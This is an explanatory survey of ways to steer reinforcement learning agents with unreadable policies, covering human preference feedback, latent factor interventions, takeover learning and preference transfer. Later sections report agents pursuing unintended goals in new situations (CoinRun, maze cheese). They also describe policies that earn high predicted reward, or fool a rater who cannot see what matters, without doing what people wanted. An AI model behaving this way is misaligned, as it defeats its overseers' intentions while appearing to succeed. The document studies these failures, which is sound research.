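# Steering reinforcement learning agents with opaque policies: human feedback and interpretable latent factors

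## What it means to steer an agent whose policy cannot be read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and responds with an action. Its surroundings then change, and it receives a number, the reward. The function that turns states into actions is the policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and examining the inside of the network seldom shows people why it produces the actions it does.

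An agent whose policy cannot be read is hard to correct when it does not behave as its makers wanted. Researchers have tried two broad approaches. People can judge the agent's behaviour and train it on their judgements, or they can find internal variables whose meaning they know and set those variables directly. Whether these approaches compete or make up for each other's limitations depends partly on what is hidden and from whom.

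### A simulated robot and its policy

The Half-Cheetah is a standard test case: a flat robot in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, with a torso, a front leg and a back leg, free to move only in a vertical plane. In the current version, which the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documents, the state is a list of 17 numbers. Eight are positions (the height and angle of the body and the angles of six joints) and nine are velocities. The action is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each thigh, shin and foot. The reward at each step is

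reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

A run lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and does not end early even if the robot falls over.

This reward depends only on speed and effort. An agent that gallops and one that scrapes along on its head earn the same reward if they move equally fast and use equal torque. Anyone who cares about the difference has to steer the agent, which means changing its behavior in a direction they choose, either through further training or while it runs.

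The policy is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the weights of the network that computes it. A small network for this robot, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, has 5,702 weights. The documentation names all 17 inputs and six outputs, but the weights between them have no names, and a person who reads them one by one learns nothing about how the robot will run.

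As a state passes through the network, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. A latent factor is one of these activations, or a direction in the space of activations. It is interpretable if people can say what it stands for and predict what changing it does. Both conditions matter for steering. If an activation rises whenever the Half-Cheetah's legs spread, but raising it by hand leaves the legs where they are, people can use it to monitor the robot but not to control it. A latent intervention sets or shifts a latent factor in order to change behaviour.

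### Three degrees of access

People often call a policy like this a black box. The phrase covers three situations that permit quite different kinds of steering.

Sometimes a person can see only an agent's behaviour, as when a customer uses it through an interface or a rater watches videos of a robot. Such a person can still say which of two pieces of behaviour is better, but the judgement changes nothing unless somebody else can train the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters only pairs of clips one to two seconds long, while a training algorithm with full access to the weights updated the policy. Preference feedback therefore requires much more of whoever runs the training than of the judge. If nobody will retrain the policy, an outsider can only choose its inputs, block some of its actions or stop using it.

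A developer who has trained an agent usually has the weights but cannot read them. The developer can still do much more than the customer, including retraining the policy on any signal, such as human preferences, running it on any state, and recording or overwriting any activation. But the developer cannot predict what overwriting an activation will do. Setting the forty-first unit of a layer to 3 will probably affect the robot's behaviour, but only a trial will show how. With this degree of access, steering from the inside requires a search, and a developer who finds a unit with a stable and recognisable effect has found a readable factor.

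Latent intervention becomes fully possible once some internal factors are readable. A person can then set a factor while the agent runs, expect a particular result, and restore the old value afterwards, all without any training. The rest of the network can remain unreadable. *Towards Governing Agent's Efficacy* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a network built to have readable factors, in which one part computes the factors from the state and another turns them into actions, but neither part is itself readable. People may therefore know what a factor does to the robot's legs without knowing why the network gave it a high value at that moment.

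From here on, a policy is called opaque if people cannot access its inner workings, or can access them but cannot interpret the numbers. Access and understanding can differ from person to person, and they can change over time, since training or later analysis may make part of the policy readable.

### Two backflips

Two simulated backflips, published about a year apart, show the two ways of steering on similar machines.

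Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with the Hopper, a one-legged robot with a torso on top. It is a simpler body than the Half-Cheetah: the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* lists 11 state numbers and three torques. A person compared pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip, a reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy trained on the predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. (The 2017 paper at one point describes the learned reward as a "latent factor", meaning a variable that explains the human's judgements. It is not a factor inside the policy.)

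The hour of human time is small compared with the roughly 70 hours of simulated experience that the policy gathered in the background, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The same post says the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from feedback. By default, today's Hopper ends a run once the torso tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which would cut off any backflip near its start. Christiano and colleagues had replaced such endings with penalties in all their robot tasks, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the goal that no human had supplied.

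Yang and colleagues trained a policy for the Half-Cheetah robot using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and an additional objective that pushed one layer of the network towards separately meaningful factors. They then varied one factor at a time from −5 to 5, holding the other factors tied to the robot's actions at zero, and watched how the robot moved. Single factors controlled recognisable parts of its movement, such as spreading the legs or gathering them. The researchers also controlled the first and second factors together to produce a backflip, which was different from the behaviour the policy had learned.

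It is unclear how many factors they had to sort through. The captions in Yang and colleagues list three actions and six factors for the Half-Cheetah, and six actions and 12 factors for the Hopper. The standard Half-Cheetah has six actions and the standard Hopper has three, so the captions are probably swapped, and the Half-Cheetah's policy probably had 12 factors, six of them tied to actions. Either number is small enough for a person to try every factor in turn.

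| | Hopper, 2017 | Half-Cheetah, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Christiano and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| Standard body | 3 torques, 11 state numbers | 6 torques, 17 state numbers |
| What people did | Compared 900 pairs of clips | Tried each factor, then controlled two |
| Human time | Under an hour | Not reported |
| Training behind the result | About 70 simulated hours | Amount not reported |
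| Evidence | Video and a description; no success rate | One illustrated example; no success rate |
| End product | A policy that flips unaided | The trained policy, flipping while people control two factors |

Yang and colleagues presented their method as a response to that of Christiano and colleagues. They argued that reinforcement learning is valuable because it finds solutions people would not have thought of, citing the unprecedented winning moves of the Go program AlphaGo, and that too much regulation would waste that potential. In their view, interfering with learning as Christiano and colleagues did "may not be efficient in governing RL agents", and they preferred to control an agent after it had been optimised. They call this "ex post facto governance" in the abstract of the conference version, *Towards Governing Agent’s Efficacy* (2019).

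This criticism is weaker than it may look, because it is hedged and Yang and colleagues give no measurement of efficiency with it. Later in the paper, they cite the Hopper's backflip as an example of what a reward based on human preferences can teach, and in the next sentence they mention "a promising result of human enforcements on an RL model". Grammatically, that praise refers to their own method, though a reader could take it to cover the 2017 result as well. On either reading, they do not claim that preference feedback fails.

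The 2018 method also affects learning, because its additional objective acts on the policy throughout training. Yang and colleagues kept the weight of that objective small so as "not to confuse the policy network too much". Their method changes how the policy represents its situation, whereas Christiano and colleagues changed what the policy is rewarded for. Changing the representation plausibly places fewer restrictions on the solutions an agent can discover than changing the reward does. But Yang and colleagues could steer the trained agent only because they had prepared for it during training, so a developer who already has a finished, unreadable policy cannot simply adopt their procedure.

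### Why the backflips do not settle the matter

The difference between 900 comparisons and two factors does not show that the second method takes far less human effort. The bodies differ, and neither paper indicates how hard a backflip is for one relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues also trained a Half-Cheetah from preferences, with 800 comparisons in under an hour, but they taught it to move forward on one leg. Neither group used both methods to produce the same behaviour on the same robot.

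The results are also thinly documented. The 2018 paper shows a single sequence of images. It does not report how many settings the researchers tried before they found the flip, how often the flip worked, or whether it depended on the position from which the robot started. The 2017 evidence is somewhat better, since the paper describes the flips as consistent and points to a video, but there is no success rate there either, and the people who gave the feedback were the researchers themselves. (For most of the standard robot tasks they had hired contractors.)

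A count of two factors leaves out the effort of training the readable network. Preference feedback takes about an hour of human attention and a training run for every new behaviour. Latent intervention takes a lot of effort at the start, when the network is trained with its additional objective, and perhaps a little for each behaviour after that. Either method could take less effort overall for a single backflip. Latent intervention might take much less for twenty different behaviours, if factors that formed while the robot was learning to run can produce all twenty, though Yang and colleagues demonstrated only one.

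A proper comparison would use the same body and target behaviour for both methods, and judges would score many runs of each without knowing which method produced them. It would also count the human time and computation each method needs, including the time people spend working out what the factors mean.

### A test for complementarity

If both methods can produce a backflip, they may be substitutes, in which case people should use whichever takes fewer resources. Anyone who calls them complementary is also claiming that each method supplies something the other lacks, and that the two together do better than either alone.

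Preference feedback gives the agent a goal. A person training an agent to do a backflip need only recognise a good one, and does not have to do one themselves, write a formula for it or know anything about neural networks. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the system as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. But the policy is as unreadable after 900 comparisons as it was before them.

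Latent factors have the opposite strengths. Changing one takes effect at once, can be undone, and alters a property people can name. But a factor for spreading the legs doesn't show whether anyone wants the legs spread. In 2018, Yang and colleagues had to watch their robot and decide for themselves which movements amounted to a backflip. Their work therefore also relied on human judgement, but nobody recorded that judgement and no network learned from it.

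The second claim is harder to establish. The two methods are at least compatible, since Christiano and colleagues note that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on the learned reward. A policy with a readable layer could therefore, in principle, replace an opaque one. But combining the methods might not help. The objective that makes factors readable might make the policy worse at its task, and setting a factor by hand might put the network into a condition that never arose in training. Learning what the factors mean also takes time that a person could spend making more comparisons.

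For that reason the test has to hold the budget fixed. Let B be the total budget of human time and computation. Let P(B) be the score that preference feedback achieves alone with that budget, F(B) the score of latent intervention alone, and C(B) the score of the combination. The methods are complementary at that budget if

C(B) > max(P(B), F(B))

The comparison must be with the stronger of the two methods. The budget for F and C must include training the readable network or searching for factors in an existing one. The score should come from something other than the reward model, such as a success rate that independent judges assign, because a policy can earn a high predicted reward without doing what people wanted. It should also cover situations that did not occur in training, since a method that looks superfluous in familiar situations might be worth using in new ones.

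The answer may well differ between tasks and budgets, and it also depends on access. A person who sees only the agent's behaviour has no factors to set, so they cannot use the combination. They can at most give judgements to somebody who has access to the network's internals.

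## How human feedback changes a policy without reading it

A rater who compares two clips records only which one is better. Training has to turn a few hundred of these choices into changes to thousands of weights that the rater has never seen. Christiano and colleagues did this with a reward model, a second neural network that learns from the choices and supplies the reward used to train the policy.

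### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. A program cuts short clips of the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". If the answer is "can't tell", the program discards the pair. The reward model trains on the stored answers.

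The processes have to keep running together because the policy keeps changing. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons while the policy was still moving at random. They collected the rest during training, at a decreasing rate, so people also judged movements that only a partly trained robot makes.

The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, instead of choosing pairs at random. This was a rough way to collect human answers where the predictions were least certain, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

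### From choices to rewards

The reward model takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total predicted reward, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

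Suppose the totals are 2.0 and 1.0. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the model predicts a 73.1% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Totals of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predictions before training the policy on them.

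People also sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the prediction from 73.1% to 70.8% (0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50%).

To fit the reward model, they minimised the sum over all comparisons of

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

Here P₂ is 1 − P₁, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer as 1 and 0 if they chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. With P₁ at 73.1%, the loss is 0.31 if the person agrees with the prediction, 1.31 if they disagree, and 0.81 for a tie. An answer that contradicts the prediction also pushes the two totals together 2.7 times as strongly as an answer that confirms it pushes them apart.

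The assumption about random answers matters more when the two clips' totals are far apart. If the totals are 10 and 0 and the person picks the second clip by mistake, the loss is 10 without the assumption and about 3 with it, so a single mistake cannot dominate the fit.

### What the training algorithm needs from the policy

Once the reward model supplies a reward, the policy can learn by ordinary trial and error. Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which make an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. In its simplest form, the update is

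change in weights = learning rate × (how much better than expected) × gradient of ln π(a | s)

The gradient contains one number per weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the action. If the number for a weight is 0.4, the action turned out 0.5 better than expected, and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.002. Software updates every weight this way at once, without anyone needing to know what any weight stands for.

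The other steps do not involve the weights. The rater sees video, and the reward model receives observations and actions. Two policies that behaved identically but worked differently inside would produce the same clips and earn the same judgements. For the same reason, feedback can leave a policy pursuing a goal that just happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

The reward model is usually as opaque as the policy. For the robot tasks, it was a network with two layers of 64 units. Other researchers have since tried to build readable reward models.

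### What the 2017 experiments found

Much of the evidence in the 2017 paper comes from agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on synthetic labels instead of human ones. A program generated these labels by looking up the task's true reward and always choosing the clip that had earned more. This made experiments easier to repeat, but the labels had none of the errors and inconsistencies that arise when people get tired, misread the screen or change their minds.

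On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Real human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results are single runs, whereas each synthetic curve averages five. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks, including Half-Cheetah.

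The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques from the tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. The match is therefore with a reward that excludes this penalty.

Results on seven Atari video games were mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched those trained on the true score in *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They approached that level more slowly in *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and improved a lot without reaching it in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. People gave 5,500 labels per game, and these usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. With human labels, the *Qbert* agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with the standard algorithm. An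 agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels that a program generated from the true score. When all the labels dated from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy then moved into situations those clips did not cover. Because the synthetic labels contained no human error, the failure came from when the labels were collected.

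Clip length and question type also mattered. People took a while to understand very short clips, and comparing single frames would have taken many more comparisons to reach the same results. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

### Praise and blame in real time

Comparisons let the policy train for hours while the rater does something else. In an older approach, a person praises or scolds the agent as it acts, as people do when training dogs. One difficulty is deciding what this feedback means. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats it as a score for an action in a given situation, regardless of how the agent normally behaves there.

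MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption on people. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. On its first two walks, the dog followed a script that depended on the participant's group: it crossed the green squares, took a detour around them or took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog was scripted to take the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the ratings of the third walk's first step, which was identical for everyone.

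| The dog's first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Across the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen bad behaviour tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. Individual ratings varied widely, but the difference between the first group and each of the other two was statistically significant. (The researchers had also told participants in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so the ratings may partly reflect that description.)

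MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected total if the agent acts as it usually does. Suppose crossing the green squares earns a total reward of 0, the detour 6, and the shortest route 10. The detour's advantage, Q − V, is then +6 for a dog that normally crosses the green squares, 0 for one that normally takes the detour, and −4 for one that normally takes the shortest route.

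If feedback followed the advantage, a dog that repeats its usual detour should get a rating near zero, but participants in the experiment gave it the lowest average rating of all. They may have been punishing its failure to improve. The study is good evidence that people's feedback depends on what the agent currently does, but weaker evidence that the feedback follows the advantage.

The researchers built an algorithm on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It needs no reward model because it uses the trainer's numerical feedback directly in the policy update, in place of the estimate of how much better than expected the action was. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy stays the same, so people can stop praising behaviour the agent has already learned. Under TAMER, the agent can unlearn a behaviour when praise for it tails off. COACH also allows for human reaction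 time, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, by applying feedback to slightly earlier actions.

To give exact advantages, a trainer would have to look at the agent's action probabilities. In practice, trainers estimate the agent's habits by watching it. Their real-time feedback therefore depends on the policy, but they do not have to read the policy to give it.

The conference version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* used simulated feedback to compare COACH with other algorithms. The researchers then trained five behaviours on a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was meant for. They proved that a modified version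 converges for all three.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which makes it impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours of play to master. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a network to imitate the rater. Fifty adults with no training in the task rated an agent continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse up and down. The network then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes. In two maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback, but in a simple bowling game there was little difference.

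The raters were real people, and there were far more of them than in most such studies. But the agents also received the game's own reward for finding the treasure or catching the opponent. The raters sped up learning towards a goal the programmers had already defined, which is easier than supplying the goal.

### Taking over the controls

When an agent lets a car drift towards a barrier, a person watching will usually grab the wheel rather than rate the agent's driving. This takeover changes the agent's behaviour immediately, before any learning happens, and also shows what the agent should have done.

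In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a driving agent while a person watches and can intervene. When the agent proposes an action, a simple model predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, about a second, if the agent keeps repeating that action. The screen shows this path as a row of dots, and if it leads to a crash, the person takes over with a game controller.

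The method treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action a⁺ over the agent's proposed action a⁻. It applies this preference both to the current state and to the next few predicted states, which the car may never reach because the person has intervened. The policy then trains directly on

loss = −ln σ(β ln π(a⁺ | s) − β ln π(a⁻ | s))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a scaling constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the clips' total rewards, so there is no separate reward model. A second term trains the policy to copy what the person did while in control.

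Extending a correction into the future is risky because a left turn may be correct now but wrong half a second later. In the driving tests, success was highest when the method extended each correction over four predicted steps, and it fell when corrections extended much further.

A real person controlled 2,900 of the policy's 10,000 training steps in the MetaDrive driving simulator, in an experiment that took 12 minutes. The trained policy then completed 76% of unfamiliar test routes without help, while the human completed 95%. The best earlier takeover method in the comparison reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps. A policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of recorded human driving had a success rate of zero, which suggests that correcting the agent's own mistakes teaches it much more than demonstrating good driving.

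The remaining experiments, which cover two robot-arm tasks and the tests that removed parts of the method, simulated the expert with another neural network that took over according to a fixed rule. With this expert, the full driving method succeeded 81% of the time. Success fell to 42% without the preference loss and to 4% without the copying term, so preferences inferred from takeovers were of little use by themselves.

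Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. That assumption is reasonable for driving but would be a poor one for the Hopper's backflip, which few people could produce by controlling the joints themselves. People need less skill to compare behaviors than to take over, but takeover gives the algorithm more to learn from when they have that skill.

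### Written comments

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a comment can describe which part of the behaviour was wrong and what would have been better. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) used a large language model to translate such comments into training data.

The test environment is a grid of five by ten squares, with pictures of household objects as landmarks. An agent takes ten steps, each up or to the right, and should follow a path that the human can see but the agent cannot. The human might write that the first two steps are correct and that the agent should go above the clock. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the comment, the route and the positions of the landmarks, and marks particular squares as good or bad. The reward model updates its estimate for those squares, and a planning algorithm computes the best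 route.

Twenty-six people, mostly university students, provided 772 pieces of feedback across four conditions. Each experiment allowed four comments, comparisons or ratings. When participants had brief instructions on how to phrase their comments, 25.5% of the learned routes matched the target exactly. None matched when participants commented without those instructions or gave comparisons. Uninstructed participants wrote comments like "follow the gray path", which were useless because the language model had no information about where the path was. The average number of wrong steps did not differ significantly between uninstructed comments and comparisons.

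The advantage of written comments therefore depended on telling people what the system could interpret. The setting also suited comments well, because it had a small grid, named landmarks and a planner instead of a neural policy. The experiment equalised the number of responses but not the time people spent on them. Writing a comment, which averaged 17 words, probably takes longer than choosing between two routes, so the result does not show that comments are a better use of people's time.

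The researchers then trained neural policies for a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, with one of them writing all the feedback. With ten comments, the cube agent produced an orange X on the front face, while an agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares right. Several of the comments state that the goal is an orange X made of five squares. This is a sensible way to steer an agent, but it tests a language model's ability to turn a stated goal into rewards more than its ability to learn from criticism.

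### Carrying preferences over to a new task

All of these methods need new human feedback for each new task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, tried to reuse judgements from earlier tasks instead. They collected 100 real human comparisons for each of a few source tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button with a robot arm, and none for the new task. The annotators were graduate students and staff who already knew something about robot manipulation.

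The method first trains an encoder that turns each clip into a list of numbers. It subtracts one clip's list from the other's and compresses the difference, so each comparison becomes a point in a learned space. Training moves comparisons from different tasks into the same region of this space while keeping those with different labels apart. When the robot starts the new task, its clips go through the same process. An algorithm matches each new pair to old pairs in similar positions, and a weighted vote of those matches determines its label. A label counts for less if the vote is split or the pair looks unlike anything in the source tasks. A reward model then trains on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.

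(The learned space describes clips and comparisons. It is not a set of latent factors inside the policy, which stays opaque.)

In simulation, policies trained this way matched or beat the strongest comparison methods. Wang and colleagues' abstract says they matched or exceeded methods "trained with real human feedback", which overstates what they tested. The preference-based method among the strongest used labels computed from the true reward. Only one comparison method used real human labels on the new task. It did badly with 100 labels, but it had originally relied on about 10,000 spread over ten tasks. Methods trained on error-free labels are usually harder to match than those trained on human labels, so the claim may well be true. It still should be checked, because human labels produced better results than computed ones on Ant and *Enduro* in 2017.

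The researchers also moved two of the policies from simulation to a physical robot arm. The arm stacked one cube on another in seven of ten attempts and put an object into a container in six of ten. With an earlier transfer method, it succeeded in two and one of ten, respectively. The new method did better on both tasks, but ten attempts per task is too few to measure the size of the gap. The approach also assumes that the tasks are related. Preferences about reaching efficiently may carry over from a drawer to a door, but the robot cannot learn preferences about something that never came up in the source tasks.

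### What a judgement costs

Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments answered the average question in three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for the same training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would bring diminishing returns, since human time was no longer much more expensive than computing.

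The cost of feedback in recent studies is harder to compare because the judgements differ. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues paid each participant $10 for about half an hour, an average of 34 cents and roughly a minute per piece of feedback, including time spent reading instructions. The 34 cents is nearly 50 times the 2017 price per label, although the average covers comparisons and short ratings as well as full comments. Wang and colleagues needed 300 human labels with three source tasks. Giving that many labels would take 15 to 25 minutes at the speed of the 2017 contractors, and the same labels could serve several new tasks.

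Takeover requires sustained attention more than it requires labels. The driver in the study by Cai and colleagues controlled the car for 29% of the steps but had to watch the screen throughout. Twelve minutes of this is manageable in a simulator. On a real road, each mistake the agent makes while learning could also wreck a car, and Cai and colleagues have not tested their method on a physical vehicle or robot.

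## What feedback on behaviour leaves undecided

Labels on clips give information only about the situations in those clips. If two policies behave alike in all of those situations, no number of labels can distinguish them, even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere.

### The cheese and the corner

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which the cheese is always in the top right corner. People compare clips of its runs and prefer those in which it reaches the cheese quickly. A policy that heads for the cheese wherever it is would satisfy them, but so would a policy that heads for the top right corner. Both take the same route in every maze people see, so they receive the same feedback.

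Bayes' rule puts numbers on this limit:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | cheese) / P(evidence | corner)

Each label is equally probable under both goals, so someone who starts out considering the two goals equally likely will still do so however many labels they see.

Now suppose the cheese is in the bottom left. An agent heading for the cheese reaches it on 90% of runs, while an agent heading for the corner comes across it on 10%. Reaching the cheese is therefore nine times as likely under the cheese goal, so seeing the agent do it moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favour of that goal. A second success in another such maze would raise them to 81 to 1, if the runs are independent.

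The position of the cheese changed the agent's odds of reaching it, without anyone having to label the run. A label becomes useful if the agent goes to the corner instead, because people prefer runs that reach the cheese, and training can use that preference to correct the agent.

Even odds are only a convenient starting assumption. Training may strongly favour whichever goal is easier to learn, which may not be the one people intended. The limit also applies to rewards that a programmer writes by hand, so it isn't a defect of human judgement.

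### Three separate gaps

Between what a person wants and what a policy does, the reward model may misread the person, the policy may learn another goal from a correct reward, or the person may not see what matters. Each problem leaves a different trace when it occurs alone:

| What goes wrong | Predicted reward | Person's verdict on what they see | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model misreads the person | High | Poor | Poor |
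| The policy learns another goal | Low in new situations | Poor | Poor |
| The person cannot see what matters | High | Good | Poor |

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward while doing the wrong thing, whereas an agent that has learned a different goal scores poorly even on the reward it was trained on.

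Misreading would disappear under ideal conditions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof about a person who sees everything and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. This person's choice probabilities over all possible pairs of runs determine the total reward of every run up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. In practice, reward models learn from a few hundred or a few thousand choices between clips that the policy happened to produce. The reward model for the *Pong* agent that rallied endlessly had learned only from clips recorded at the start of training.

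A wrong assumption about how people choose can also lead to wrong rewards. A system that treated the ratings in MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment as fixed scores would learn from some people that a step was good and from others that the same step was bad, depending on how each person's dog had behaved before.

More data can't always expose such a mistake. A person who likes safe driving and picks the safer clip 80% of the time makes the same choices as a person who likes crashes but mistakenly picks the safer clip 80% of the time. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so ruling out the implausible second one requires an assumption about people.

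### A correct reward and another goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that just happened to coincide with the intended one during training. For example, the agent might run smoothly through an unfamiliar maze to the wrong place, whereas an agent that had lost its skill would get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations, using programmed rewards that were correct throughout. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. In mazes, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. (Another network, trained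 with cheese anywhere in a block of squares at the top right, sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).)

The goal an agent learns can depend on colour or type of object rather than place. One agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

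We can know that an agent has learned an unintended goal without knowing which one. The *CoinRun* agent might have learned to go right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, so someone using them to predict where the agent was heading would have expected it to stop there.

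### What earlier training leaves behind

People usually apply feedback to a policy that has already learned some behaviours, and retraining it on the new reward may not remove its old goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 298 agents in eight-by-eight mazes, without using human feedback. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, and most then learned to reach a different object over another three million steps. Some training mazes also contained an object that did not affect the reward. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

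The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted the agents most.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new feature. For example, retraining an agent from red diamonds to red crosses mostly strengthened its preference for red.

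Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, describes an agent by ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. (The numbers belong to a separate model of the agent's preferences. They are not latent factors inside the policy.) They determine a value v for every object, and the predicted probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is

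P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. Simulated training on a goal g moves its value to a fixed level. If there is no other object in the training mazes, the value of any object x moves in proportion to its similarity to the goal:

change in v_x = s(x, g) / s(g, g) × change in v_g

The researchers fitted the similarities s to the behaviour of all the agents together. In the fitted model, training on red crosses raises their value from −1.38 to 1.43. A blue cross's similarity to a red cross is 63% of a red cross's similarity to itself, so its value rises 63% as much, from −1.19 to 0.57. A red ring's similarity to a red cross is 25% on the same scale, so its value rises from −2.03 to −1.34. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the formula therefore predicts that the agent reaches the cross first on about 58% of runs, the ring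 first on 9% and neither on 33%.

This also explains why the old preference persists. Training on red crosses barely changes the value of blue diamonds, because the two are so different, and the new reward doesn't penalise the old preference. If the agent already values red, a red cross starts closer to its final value, so the agent learns less about crosses.

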